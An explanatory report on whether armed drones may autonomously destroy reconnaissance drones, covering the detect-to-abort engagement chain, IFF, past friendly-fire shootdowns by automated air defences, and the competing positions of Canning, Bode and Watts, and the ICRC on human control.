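# Autonomous attacks by drones on other drones, and the record of automated weapons firing on friendly aircraft

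## Armed drones, reconnaissance drones and how an automatic engagement works

A drone is an aircraft that flies with nobody on board. Armed forces use reconnaissance drones to observe and report, and armed drones to attack. An armed drone either carries a weapon or is itself the weapon. An interceptor drone is an armed drone that destroys other drones, usually by ramming them or exploding beside them. Software can now carry out most steps of such an attack, and in some weapons all of them. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by an operator. Lawyers, officers and campaigners disagree over whether an armed drone may destroy a reconnaissance drone autonomously. The case looks easier than most because the target has no crew, but friendly drones and crewed aircraft share the same sky, and automated air defences have a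 record of friendly fire, meaning mistaken attacks on one's own or an ally's people or machines.

Suppose an armed drone patrolling a few kilometres behind a front line detects a small aircraft circling slowly at about 100 metres. The aircraft looks like a reconnaissance drone. It may be an enemy drone finding targets for artillery, or it may belong to the neighbouring brigade, an ally or a television crew. A person or a machine has to decide whether to fire, and waiting is risky. *Small Drones, Big Problems*, published by Inside Unmanned Systems, cites the June 2026 handbook of a Pentagon counter-drone task force for the point that a reconnaissance drone can succeed by recording a few minutes of video, even if it never gets home.

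### From detection to abort

An engagement, strictly defined, runs from the decision to fire at a target to the hit or miss, but much of what goes wrong happens before that decision. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study of friendly fire for the US Congress, found that very few cases came from mechanical malfunction alone. In almost all cases, people acted deliberately on a mistaken belief, and correct information at any earlier step could have stopped the shot. The steps are detect, track, classify, identify, decide, fire and, if necessary, abort.

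A sensor detects energy from an object and registers a contact, which means only that something is there. Radar supplies range, direction and speed. Cameras pick up light or heat, microphones pick up motors and propellers, and radio receivers pick up the signals between a drone and its operator. Each sensor can miss a drone. Small drones return a weak radar echo, and a practised operator will fly low, behind terrain and buildings, or with the sun behind the aircraft, according to the US Army's manual for brigades and smaller units, *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023). A drone on a pre-programmed route can fly with its control link switched off, which leaves a radio receiver little to detect. Where there is heavy radio traffic, a receiver may also miss a drone that does transmit.

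Tracking software joins successive contacts into a track, the record of one moving object's position, speed, height and direction. To do this, it must determine whether each new echo came from the same aircraft as an earlier one. When two drones cross, or one passes behind a hill and another comes out, the software can attach the new echo to the wrong track, along with any label that track already has. Some equipment gives the operator only a circle of probable position or a line of bearing, rather than an exact point.

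Classification uses an object's track, and any images, to label it as an aircraft, missile or drone, and then perhaps as a fixed-wing or four-rotor drone. Shape can easily mislead. According to a trade-journal review cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, the Soviet Su-27 fighter resembled the American F-14 from head-on and the F-16 from certain other angles. Speed and direction can also mislead. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the software of a Patriot battery, an American ground-based air-defence missile system, classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile in 2003, and the battery shot it down. A missile has no crew and leaves seconds to react, so the label changes which rules apply and how long people think they have to respond.

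Identification determines whether an object is friendly, enemy, neutral or unknown. Even classifying a drone perfectly may barely help identify it, because both sides can fly the same model. Crewed forces had the same problem in the 1991 Gulf War, when Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew the same French-made aircraft as France. Identification sometimes fails. In December 2023, unidentified drones appeared on and off for 17 days over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia, and the Air Force moved its F-22 fighters away before officials could establish what was flying, who was flying it or why.

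The decision whether to attack, and by what means, depends on the drone's identity, the apparent danger and the rules of engagement, which are a force's standing instructions on when it may fire. US Army units work under one of three weapon control statuses. Under "weapons free" they may engage any drone that they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may engage only drones that they have identified as hostile. Under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. So with the same sensor readings, units may attack the still unknown drone circling near the front under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

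Whether to presume an unknown aircraft hostile or friendly depends on the consequences of a mistake. The Office of Technology Assessment contrasted defending an aircraft carrier with defending a wide area of land. A single attacker that gets through can cripple a carrier, so in wartime the US Navy presumed an approaching aircraft hostile until proven otherwise. Fighters covering a wide area had further layers of defence behind them and could give an unknown aircraft the benefit of the doubt. A decision can fail because the commander chose the wrong presumption or because fear shifted it. In training exercises, air-defence crews who had just come under attack were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile.

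A weapon can miss, or a guided weapon can lock on to the wrong object during its approach, but modern ordnance almost always goes where the shooter aims it. This accuracy makes friendly fire more dangerous, because the first shot is often fatal and leaves no time to notice the mistake.

Aborting an attack requires new information, a person or program to act on it, and a weapon that can still receive the command. A Patriot missile, unlike a bullet, accepts course updates by radio in flight. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air-defence systems, Bode and Watts (2021) found that operators do not always know what is happening in the sky or understand how the software chose its target. They therefore dispute standard descriptions of air defence, in which a supervisor can always call off an attack.

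### Three degrees of human control

A person or a program can carry out any of these steps, but arguments about autonomy are mainly about the decision to fire. Under human approval, the patrolling drone sends back a picture and a label, keeps the circling aircraft in view and waits for an operator to approve each shot. Under supervised autonomy, the weapon selects a target and fires by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it. With no supervision, the operator may learn of the attack only afterwards. In much of the literature, these arrangements are described as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

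One unsupervised weapon, the Israeli Harpy drone, has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The same article describes the V2U, an attack drone that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that, according to Ukrainian intelligence, can select and strike targets without any link to an operator. Governments define these categories differently, which matters for the law.

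Bode and Watts use a finer scale of five levels, the first three of which fall under what this report calls human approval. At these levels, a person deliberates about a target before starting the attack, chooses from a list drawn up by a program, or accepts or rejects the single target a program proposes. At the fourth level, a person can only veto the attack within a time limit, and at the fifth, no person is involved. Bode and Watts argue that when an air-defence system works at machine speed, approval of a proposed target can in practice become a brief veto, with the operator formally consenting to the shot but having only a few seconds to object.

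The same weapon can operate at more than one of these degrees of control. A Patriot crew can run the system in automatic mode, in which it detects and fires on targets by itself, or in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. After the 2003 shootings, the US Army restricted crews to manual mode against aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles to reduce friendly fire. Crews may use either mode against ballistic missiles, and typically use automatic. Because the degree of control depends on the kind of target, correct classification matters even more: if the software labels a jet as a missile, the crew may also engage it in the wrong mode.

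Anduril's Altius drones can carry out an entire mission by themselves, and the company has marketed them with an operator "on the loop". But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, policy still requires the operator to make the final decision on each target. A weapon's capabilities are therefore weak evidence of what it did on a particular day, which also depended on the setting and its crew's orders.

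Even in a Patriot's manual mode, the computer detects and tracks objects, and the operator judges the picture it produces. The Pentagon task force's handbook divides work in a similar way, with AI sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies while people choose what to engage. Even a conscientious person can base that choice on a false picture.

### How a friendly aircraft proves itself

In identification friend or foe, or IFF, an interrogator sends a coded radio signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. The Office of Technology Assessment described the American Mark XII system as it stood in 1993. The interrogator is mounted with a radar, points the same way, and transmits on 1,030 megahertz. In the encrypted mode it sends four pulses to set the timing, then up to 32 more that carry a coded message. If the transponder finds the code valid, it replies on 1,090 megahertz with three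 pulses, after one of 16 possible delays. The radar operator matches the direction of the reply to a blip on the screen and marks it as friendly. If the code is invalid, the transponder stays silent, because an enemy who could trigger replies could use them to find every friendly aircraft in range.

A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but an enemy aircraft is only one of many possible causes of a missing reply. The transponder may have broken down. It may hold an out-of-date code, since crews had to load new Mark XII codes regularly from printed keys, and a transponder with an old key would reject a genuine query as false. The pilot may have turned it off. Several experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had turned theirs off over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, for fear that a stray query would give them away. An enemy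 may be jamming the frequency. The aircraft may be neutral, or it may never have carried a transponder, as is true of many friendly drones.

No reply, then, means "unknown". How strongly a shooter should suspect an enemy depends on how many friendly and neutral aircraft nearby would also fail to answer. Silence is suspicious where every friendly aircraft carries a working transponder, but it means very little in the patrolling drone's airspace, where half the aircraft may be small quadcopters from neighbouring units. In discussing cost, the Office of Technology Assessment similarly noted that question-and-answer systems become useful only when virtually every friendly platform in the area has one.

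An enemy can also pass as a friend by recording a valid reply and rebroadcasting it, so designers of the Mark XV, the intended successor, planned codes that would change as often as every second. The Pentagon cancelled the system in 1990, as costs and technical complexity grew.

Forces therefore add other evidence. The US Army distinguishes positive identification, which rests on observed characteristics such as the target's appearance, electronic emissions or IFF reply, from procedural identification, which rests on its position, altitude, heading, timing and manoeuvres. The Army prefers positive identification but generally combines the two. Procedural identification depends on agreements made beforehand. For example, commanders may bar friendly aircraft from a strip of airspace except for set corridors, so that missile crews can treat anything else in the strip as hostile. Since an enemy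 can discover the corridors by watching the traffic, commanders have to move them often, and after each move an aircrew or drone operator may still be following the old ones.

An aircraft's behaviour also gives clues, though some are more reliable than others. Air forces have treated aircraft flying in formation with a known enemy as hostile, which is usually correct but would misidentify a friendly fighter in close pursuit. The height and speed of the drone circling near the front fit any small quadcopter. Its route may be more informative if the armed drone or its operator has the neighbouring brigade's flight plan. If the plan never arrived, a friendly drone looks like an intruder even when it is following its planned route.

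### Reading an incident

Software and people both take part in nearly every engagement, so calling a shooting "automated" or "human error" explains little. It is more useful to ask what the software decided, who approved the shot, and where identification failed.

Software may do anything from drawing a track on a screen to releasing the weapon, and a wrong label from a computer is a software failure even when a person pressed the button. An operator may have studied the target for a minute, had a few seconds to object, or switched on automatic mode an hour earlier without approving any particular shot. Identification may fail because of a faulty transponder, an expired code, a corridor that nobody announced, or a warning that reached headquarters but was not passed on. Misidentification at the gun is often the smaller part of the problem. In a US Army breakdown of 58 direct-fire incidents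 among ground forces in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, poor coordination accounted for 45 per cent and target misidentification for 26 per cent.

A count of friendly fire should exclude drones that their own side shoots down deliberately after losing control of them. A broken radio link or a fault on board can leave a drone flying towards a border or a town with no one able to steer it. If a commander then orders a fighter to shoot it down, the pilot has identified the drone correctly, so including the loss would overstate how often software or people mistake a friend for an enemy.

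## The case for letting a drone destroy another drone unaided

The argument for letting a machine fire on its own goes back to John Canning, an engineer at the US Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, Virginia. Canning recalled in *You've just been disarmed. Have a nice day!* (2009) that the centre brought engineers and government lawyers together in September 2003 to discuss what it would take to build armed robots that could decide for themselves when to fire. The engineers already expected the law to be a major problem. According to Canning and Dabringer (2010), in *Ethical Challenges of Unmanned Systems*, the Navy's lawyers were going to require a human in the loop for any armed robot designed to target people. A robot designed to target only the "bow" or the "arrow", and never the human "archer", might be able to use its weapons autonomously.

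### Canning's proposal

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems*, a briefing from the mid-2000s, Canning proposed to "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". Forces kept an operator in charge of every weapon release so that an unmanned system would not kill someone by accident. This tied one operator to each armed machine, which hurt performance and made large numbers of machines too expensive. Under Canning's proposal, armed robots would find and destroy enemy weapons automatically. An operator would take remote control where commanders needed to attack people, for example to disable an enemy's command structure. A "dial-a-level" setting would switch the machine between the two modes.

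Canning presented this as a voluntary restriction. The law of war lets forces attack both people and things that are valid military objectives, but the proposal would let autonomous weapons target only things. Canning cited as precedents several weapons that American forces had already fielded, including Patriot and the Captor naval mine, which launched a homing torpedo at submarines and ignored surface ships. The targeted machines could have crews, as submarines do, and Canning accepted that people might die as a "secondary consequence" of an attack on equipment.

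When people were in or near the target, the robot would first warn them that it was about to destroy their weapon and give them a chance to abandon it. If they stayed, it could drive them away with a non-lethal weapon such as Active Denial, a beam that heats the skin, and then destroy what they left behind. Canning and Dabringer later distinguished weapons that a person carries, such as rifles, from those that a crew rides in, such as tanks and warships. Against a crewed vehicle, the robot might disable the engine or steering, or put a hole through the gun barrel, instead of destroying the whole vehicle. They still accepted a limited number of deaths, because the crew are lawful targets. The Register's *New Laws of Robotics proposed for US kill-bots* (2007) pointed out that this approach could let a robot decide by itself to destroy a rifle, with the death of the person holding it counted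 as collateral damage.

A reconnaissance drone circling near the front raises none of these difficulties, since nobody rides or carries it and its operator may be kilometres away, so it is an easier case than the submarine. It fits the bow-and-arrow image less neatly, because it is unarmed and works more like the archer's eyes. But Canning's scheme covered any "thing" that is a valid military objective, which would include a drone finding targets for artillery.

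Applied to drones, the argument has four premises:

1. Nobody is aboard the target, so the main moral objection to autonomous killing does not apply.
2. A mistaken shot destroys property, which the owner can replace and the shooter can pay for.
3. Jamming may cut the armed drone's radio link and leave no human able to decide.
4. The right comparison is with human error, because people also shoot at their own side.

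### Nobody aboard

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he argues that soldiers owe their enemies respect as human beings even in war, and that sending a robot to kill people treats them like vermin. Rosert and Sauer, in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, likewise want opponents of these weapons to put human dignity first. They warn that if the case for a ban rests on machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants, the weapons will become acceptable once people think machines can do so. Neither dignity nor respect is at stake when the target is an empty aircraft. Schwarz and Dorsey, two academics who support binding rules, describe proposals to prohibit weapons that target humans directly or behave unpredictably, and to regulate all others strictly. Under such rules, a predictable drone that hunted only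 drones would be regulated but not banned.

Sparrow, though a critic of autonomous weapons, also concedes that they may be able to identify legitimate targets very reliably in restricted settings, perhaps better than people can. One such setting is air-to-air combat, where military and civilian aircraft are relatively easy to tell apart. The distinction is harder to make with small drones, because an artillery unit and a television crew may fly the same quadcopter.

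The premise also depends on the software correctly identifying the target as uncrewed, and even then there may be people underneath. A quadcopter falling from 100 metres would hit the ground at about 44 metres a second, or 160 kilometres an hour, without air resistance, which would slow it considerably. An interceptor that rams it or explodes beside it adds its own wreckage. Falling debris hardly matters over an empty field, but it could injure or kill someone in a trench or street. Sparrow argues that a weapon must be able to detect civilians whom an attack might harm, as well as the target itself.

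Supporters of autonomous attacks can reply that debris falls whether a person or software decides to fire. An operator who approves the shot from an image of the sky may have no more information about the ground below than the software has. Commanders can reduce the danger beforehand by confining the armed drone to an area that civilians have left. Sparrow accepts that such limits could greatly reduce attacks on illegitimate targets. This reply works for abandoned farmland near the front, but not for a drone defending a city.

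### What a lost drone costs

Canning and Dabringer note that robots, unlike people who are killed, can be repaired or replaced. But they also credit military robots with saving lives, and they list among the benefits the "persistent stare" of drones that watch the same ground for hours. The price of a drone is therefore a poor measure of its loss to the troops who rely on that surveillance.

Discover's *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* describes how an American named Sullivan watched suspected Taliban fighters on a drone's infrared video feed from half a world away. Two of them were doing sit-ups and push-ups, which seemed wrong to him for a Taliban unit. Commanders asked their field units to check again, and one of the figures on the screen picked up a phone. They were American troops, and Sullivan stopped the missile strike with minutes to spare. If somebody had shot down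 the drone earlier that day, the troops might have died. But commanders might never have planned the strike without the video, so the story shows how much can depend on a drone's camera, but not that losing it would have killed the troops.

The "only property" premise greatly affects how sure an armed drone should be before it fires. Let *p* be the probability that the unknown drone is friendly, *F* the harm from destroying a friendly drone, and *E* the harm from leaving an enemy one alone. If the choice is between shooting now and not shooting at all, shooting does less expected harm when *pF* is smaller than (1 − *p*)*E*, or when *p* is below *E*/(*E* + *F*). If an enemy drone's survival would do ten times as much harm as the loss of a friendly one, the armed drone should fire unless the target is more than about 91 per cent likely to be friendly. If the friendly drone is protecting a patrol,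 and its loss would be as harmful as an enemy drone's survival, the threshold drops to 50 per cent. The software may well have a good estimate of *p* but no information about what the other drone was doing for its owners.

Defenders of autonomous attacks reasonably answer that holding fire also gets people killed when the drone overhead is directing artillery. A force with plenty of cheap drones can quickly replace one it loses, and Canning's proposal was meant for forces with large numbers of machines. The argument is more convincing for a battalion with many spare quadcopters than for one that depends on a single long-range aircraft.

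Payment is an even weaker remedy in a crisis between states that are not yet fighting. A government whose reconnaissance drone disappears near a border may suspect that its neighbour is trying to hide preparations for an attack. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump wrote on Twitter the next day that he had stopped retaliatory strikes ten minutes before they were due, because killing 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. The absence of a crew seems to have helped prevent a wider conflict, but the loss of the drone still nearly led to an American attack.

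Frank Sauer, a political scientist who studies autonomous weapons, told the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, that the countries leading in the technology know it brings considerable risks of escalation. Sparrow worries that governments will use robotic weapons more aggressively in peacetime because they risk no pilots, but adds that this applies equally to remotely controlled drones. Autonomy adds the possibility that a machine fires on another state's aircraft when no official has chosen to do so that day. Canning's adjustable setting partly addresses this risk. Commanders could require human approval in peacetime and allow autonomous fire once a war has begun, though they would still have to notice in time that a crisis had started.

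### When the link is cut

Even Sparrow accepts much of the military argument against relying on communications links. Remote control of long-range drones needs large amounts of satellite bandwidth, an enemy can jam the signals, and in a war between major powers the satellites would probably be among the first targets. A weapon that has to contact an operator before every difficult decision loses much of its speed and its ability to work where radio is unreliable. Horowitz (2025) makes the same point in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, citing the war in Ukraine, where jamming disrupts remotely piloted aircraft, and American planning for a Pacific war without reliable communications.

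Jamming may prevent the operator from deciding whether to fire, but the armed drone could still hold its fire or fly home. The same interference can block flight plans, transponder replies and orders to abort, so the drone may also lack the information it needs to decide well. The human may therefore be unable to intervene just when the software is most likely to mistake a friend for an enemy. Breaking Defense, a news site, noted a similar trade-off when the Pentagon revised its policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. A remotely supervised defence that keeps firing after its network fails could save lives if an enemy has jammed the network before a missile attack, but it could get people killed if the cause is a technical fault. Commanders can load flight plans into the patrolling drone before take-off and allow autonomous fire only in a small area for a short time, though a friendly drone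 that changes its route during the patrol would remain at risk.

A separate question is whether anyone is responsible for a shot that no operator approved. Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the policy, defends it on the ground that human judgment does not require a human in the loop for each shot. He gives the example of a future air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target after losing its link. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the missile, but nobody can overrule it afterwards. Horowitz sees the same chain of human decisions as with existing radar-guided missiles, with a smarter seeker. In a harder example, an uncrewed combat aircraft has orders to attack enemy bombers and launches its own missiles when it identifies them. The commander who authorised the mission remains accountable. By the same reasoning, an officer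 who sends out a patrolling drone with orders to destroy enemy reconnaissance drones is accountable for what it hits.

This seems to fit the principle that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of force, which states agreed in 2019, according to CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. Sparrow is less sure that the commander remains so clearly responsible, because the more advocates praise a weapon's ability to make complex decisions, the harder it becomes to describe the result as what the commander intended. Sparrow admits that this argument is controversial and that some autonomous weapons may be no more than tools. Horowitz's account is persuasive about who should answer for a mistake, but it gives less reason to expect fewer mistakes. Horowitz thinks autonomy works best on a "cleaner" battlefield, and small drones are far less distinctive targets than bombers.

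### Human error as the standard

Defenders of autonomy think it unfair to demand perfection from software when people make mistakes too. The Heritage Foundation's *Autonomous Military Technology* quotes the view that engineers should aim for a machine that performs better than humans on the battlefield, not an infallible one. IEEE Spectrum's *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots* grants that accidents will happen and asks whether armed robots would do more good than harm overall. Robots do not get tired or stressed, unlike air-defence crews who have just come under attack.

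Ronald Arkin, the roboticist most closely associated with this argument, adds that a robot can run a greater risk of being destroyed in order to identify its target more reliably. This is also a reason for an armed drone to delay firing, since it has no crew to protect and can fly closer for a second look.

Sparrow objects that the standard should be perfection where innocent lives are at stake. A soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants is not excused because other soldiers kill three. The objection is strong when the victims are people, but few would apply it to the loss of a quadcopter. If both sides can lose only equipment, it is reasonable to choose whichever method destroys less of it by mistake. The defenders' fourth premise is therefore strongest when the first two hold, and it weakens if the lost drone was guarding troops or the wreckage falls on a village.

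The comparison also needs evidence beyond a laboratory score. Canning and Dabringer put the chance of delivering bug-free software as complex as Arkin's system for ethical decisions at close to zero, and asked how anyone would know that the last bug was gone. This is one reason Canning preferred to restrict the targets. Human performance also varies. Sullivan recognised odd behaviour on a screen, and commanders could contact units on the ground before anyone fired. An operator with a few seconds and a blurred image has neither advantage, and software might outperform that operator while still doing worse than Sullivan.

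## The case for human approval, and for autonomy within set limits

Defenders of autonomy argue that software should be allowed to fire alone because operators are rushed. Bode and Watts conclude that designers and armies have given operators a job nobody could do well, and should restore the time and knowledge they need to decide. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would let software attack certain objects without approval if commanders first restrict what, where and for how long it may attack. Bode and Watts would have the drone patrolling near the front wait for an operator's approval, while the ICRC's limits might let it fire alone, depending on the model of drone it had found and who else was nearby.

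### A human decision on every shot

Bode and Watts first catalogued 28 air-defence systems, which at least 60 states have operated. Eleven are short-range guns and missiles that protect a ship or base, 11 defend a wider area, and six intercept ballistic missiles. They recorded, where they could find figures, how many targets each system could handle at once and how quickly it could engage a target after detecting it in automatic mode. Five of the short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper naval gun and Russia's Pantsir-S1, reportedly need about six seconds. Russia's longer-range S-400 needs nine or ten and can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. Some of these figures come from manufacturers, who have reason to advertise speed, and they describe what a system can do rather than how its crews use it. Even so, six seconds leaves an operator little time to examine a target and object to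 firing on it.

The researchers then studied four systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft. A warship with the American Aegis system, a Russian-made Buk launcher and an Iranian Tor-M1 shot down airliners in 1988, 2014 and 2020 respectively, killing all 764 people aboard the three planes. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets in 2003. Bode and Watts accept that people made mistakes in these cases, but they think "human error" is too simple an explanation. As software took over detection and tracking, operators went from working the weapon to monitoring it. They had less to do, but the remaining work was harder because they had to stay alert through long quiet periods and then spot, within seconds, a mistake in a process they could not see.

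Bode and Watts chose these systems for their failures, so the cases cannot show how often supervision fails or whether software alone would have done better. In 1988 the Aegis display correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew told their captain that it was descending. A sceptic could see that as a reason to take the decision away from people. The study is more convincing on the narrower point that having a person at the console does not guarantee a considered decision.

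The researchers' larger argument is about norms, meaning a group's shared understanding of appropriate behaviour, and how they form among armed forces. In their account, a reduced human role came to seem acceptable as each upgrade handed a little more to the software and dozens of states bought the systems, though no government ever announced that a brief veto was enough. By 2020 even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on autonomous weapons, thought that the Phalanx naval gun and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful human control, because they fire at munitions and not people, operate within tight limits, and can be overridden by an operator. Since 1987, American law has required an "affirmative human decision" before a missile defence such as Patriot uses lethal force. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied Patriot for the US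 Army, thinks that in practice a "warm body" at the controls satisfies this requirement.

An exemption for drones that hunt drones could spread in the same way. An army that gets used to it may require less of the operator when the target is a truck. This kind of drift is hard to prove, and armed forces can reverse part of it, though the rules for Patriot crews were tightened only after the 2003 shootings had killed three airmen. Bode and Watts report that the new rules of engagement required crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force's controlling authority before engaging a target.

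Bode and Watts therefore adopt a demanding standard, under which people must deliberate about the target before "any and every attack". They say that operators, besides being able to abort, must understand how the software chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, know what is happening around the weapon, and be able to question the software's choice, for example by checking it against a separate source of information. Before tapping "approve" on a box around a blurred shape, the patrolling drone's operator would need the neighbouring brigade's flight plan, or a way to call the brigade, and enough time to use it.

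Applied literally, this standard would stop a warship's guns from firing automatically at a missile six seconds away, and few of the 45 or more states that have bought such guns would accept that. It is much easier to apply to a reconnaissance drone, because no impact is imminent and an operator may have minutes to decide, though the drone can keep sending video to the enemy in that time. If jamming cuts the operator's link to the armed drone, it has to hold its fire, and some enemy drones will get away.

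Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the campaign, takes a less definite line on attacks against machines. With Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, it asks states to do three things:

- ban weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control;
- ban autonomous weapons that target people;
- regulate all other autonomous weapons so that nobody can use them without meaningful human control.

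Human Rights Watch prefers "control" to the Pentagon's term, "judgment", because control covers the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the mental decision. But in reviewing the Pentagon's 2023 policy, it conceded that a lighter approval process may be legitimate for weapons that strike only equipment and defend a place against sudden or massed attacks. A drone that goes out looking for reconnaissance drones does not fit that exception well. Human Rights Watch would clearly want meaningful control over such a drone, but its demands do not plainly require an operator to approve each shot.

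### Autonomous fire inside fixed limits

The ICRC has urged states since 2015 to agree limits on autonomous weapons, and in May 2021 it recommended new binding rules. These would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any whose effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and would place a combination of limits on the rest. The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* contains draft treaty language for these limits, including a cap on the number of engagements. The right-hand column below shows what each limit could mean for the patrolling drone.

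| Limit | What the ICRC proposes | What it could mean for the patrolling drone |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Only objects that are military by nature | It may attack purpose-built military drones |
| Time and area | A restricted period and zone | It may fire for half an hour over a two-kilometre strip |
| Scale | A maximum number of engagements | It may fire twice, then must return |
| Situation | No civilians or civilian objects present | It may patrol evacuated farmland but not a town |
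| Supervision | An operator who can intervene and switch the weapon off, as far as feasible | It keeps a live link, or carries a device that disables it |

According to the submission, existing law permits some autonomous weapons but requires people to control a weapon's effects in each attack. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains why this leads to strict limits. Someone who activates an autonomous weapon does not know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. The ICRC therefore treats the attack as beginning at activation. At that moment, the commander must make sure that every strike the weapon might carry out would be lawful, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. A commander might manage this for an evacuated strip of farmland over half an hour, but not for a whole province over a week.

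The ICRC would limit targets to objects that are military by nature, such as radars, tanks, warships and fighter jets, whose military role changes little from one hour to the next. This is tighter than a machines-only rule because it excludes other machines, but it is also looser because most of the permitted targets have crews. The ICRC would ban a weapon that reacts to a person, but not every weapon that reacts to a tank with people inside.

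The rule is tighter because it excludes civilian objects that become targets only because of how someone uses them. The ICRC's example is utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. A weapon programmed to attack such trucks could easily hit similar ones carrying fleeing civilians. A commercial quadcopter used to find targets for artillery seems to present the same problem, since a television crew may be flying the same model. If so, the ICRC's limits would stop the patrolling drone from attacking ordinary quadcopters on its own, even though these may be half the aircraft around it. Many commanders would find that a severe restriction.

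The ICRC wrote these limits to protect civilians and soldiers who can no longer fight, and they do less to protect friendly forces. The limit on targets does not protect a neighbouring brigade's military drone, because that drone is also military by nature. The limits on time and area are more useful, because a commander can tell other units to keep their drones out of a small zone for half an hour, but this works only if the warning reaches them.

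The ban on unpredictable weapons could affect drone hunters even more, because software that recognises objects in images usually relies on machine learning. The ICRC worries most about programs that keep changing after activation, but it also lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable. Engineers can freeze a classifier before a mission so that it does not change in flight, but they may still be unable to explain why it mistook one aircraft for another. The ICRC's wording does not settle whether such a weapon is predictable enough. When the proposals came out, one observer told the news site Defense One (2021) to expect a debate over the meaning of "unpredictable" and the kinds of human involvement the rules would require.

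The ICRC is more permissive than Bode and Watts about what a weapon may do when it is jammed. It wants supervision "to the maximum extent feasible", and where that isn't feasible it wants the weapon to be able to destroy or disable itself. A drone that had lost its link might therefore keep seeking and attacking targets inside its zone until a timer disarmed it. That would depart from current practice as the ICRC describes it, in which people supervise almost all autonomous weapons in real time and many of the weapons stay in one place.

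### When the label is wrong

The main objection to Canning's proposal to allow autonomous fire only at uncrewed machines is that the weapon would fire at whatever its software labels as uncrewed. In 2003 Patriot software labelled a Tornado with two men aboard as a missile. Missiles are uncrewed, so the rule would have permitted that shot, although its purpose is to keep autonomous weapons from firing at people. The Patriot's crew also accepted the label, so the case counts against hasty human approval too.

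The ICRC's limits also depend on the software labeling its target correctly, but less so. Limits on area and time reduce the chance that a friendly jet is there for the software to mistake for a missile.

Designers cannot remove this problem just by describing the target more exactly. Bode and Watts explain that if designers defined a missile by a single speed and angle of approach, the system would fail to recognise one that flew slightly slower or came from a different direction. Designers therefore set a range of values. With a wider range, the system overlooks fewer missiles, but a crewed aircraft's speed and angle are more likely to fall within it.

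Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) extends the objection to software that learns from examples. A program may report 92 per cent confidence and still be wrong, because that figure reflects its training data. It may mislabel, with high confidence, an allied vehicle that resembles enemy ones in that data, and every unit running the same model will repeat the mistake. The article's example is an imaginary convoy, which shows how such a failure could happen but not how often. The article also contrasts this with 2003, when it says the fault lay in a single battery. That contrast is too sharp, since Bode and Watts found that classification problems in the Patriot system were a major factor in both shootings that year.

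A defender of the machines-only rule can reply that a small reconnaissance drone is much easier to tell from a crewed aircraft than a missile is. A jet and a missile may share a speed and a heading, but a returning fighter does not circle slowly at an altitude of 100 metres, as a small drone might. A helicopter can fly that way, but it is many times larger than a quadcopter.

The destruction of the Ukrainian airliner over Tehran in 2020 gives this reply some indirect support. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the plane for a cruise missile. According to Bode and Watts, airliners and cruise missiles fly so differently that the Tor-M1's software would not have confused them, which suggests that the system was in manual mode. If they are right, a crew expecting an attack made an error that the software would have avoided.

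An armed drone must measure distance, for example with radar or a laser, to tell aircraft apart by size. A quadcopter half a metre across and 500 metres away takes up as much of a camera's view as a ten-metre helicopter ten kilometres away. Once the distance is known, a good camera helps with the shape. Bode and Watts quote Thales, the maker of the Crotale missile system, as saying that an infrared camera can distinguish a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone where radar shows only that something is flying. This is a sales claim about what a person can see on a screen, but a second kind of sensor would plausibly prevent some mistakes.

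The reply works only for small drones. The Global Hawk that Iran shot down in 2019 had a wingspan close to that of a Boeing 737, and some medium-sized drones fly at the heights and speeds of light aircraft. A rule that allowed autonomous fire only at slow objects less than a metre across would be much safer for pilots than one that allowed it at any drone. But the narrower rule would spare the larger reconnaissance drones, which are often the most valuable. Widening the target profile to include them would put crewed aircraft at risk again.

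The reply is persuasive for small drones circling near the front. Software that measures size, speed and distance should rarely mistake one for a crewed aircraft. It is more likely to identify a drone correctly but destroy a friendly one from the neighbouring brigade.

### Where the three answers part

Canning would let machines attack other machines on their own, Bode and Watts want a person to deliberate over every attack, and the ICRC would allow some autonomous attacks within limits. The choice between these positions depends on four questions.

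The ICRC reads existing law as allowing some autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about how much the law allows, and a force's own policy may be stricter.

The case for human approval also depends on how much time the operator has. If there is usually a minute or more before a reconnaissance drone escapes or does serious harm, requiring approval has little downside. If the operator has only seconds, or no working link to the interceptor, requiring approval often means letting the drone go.

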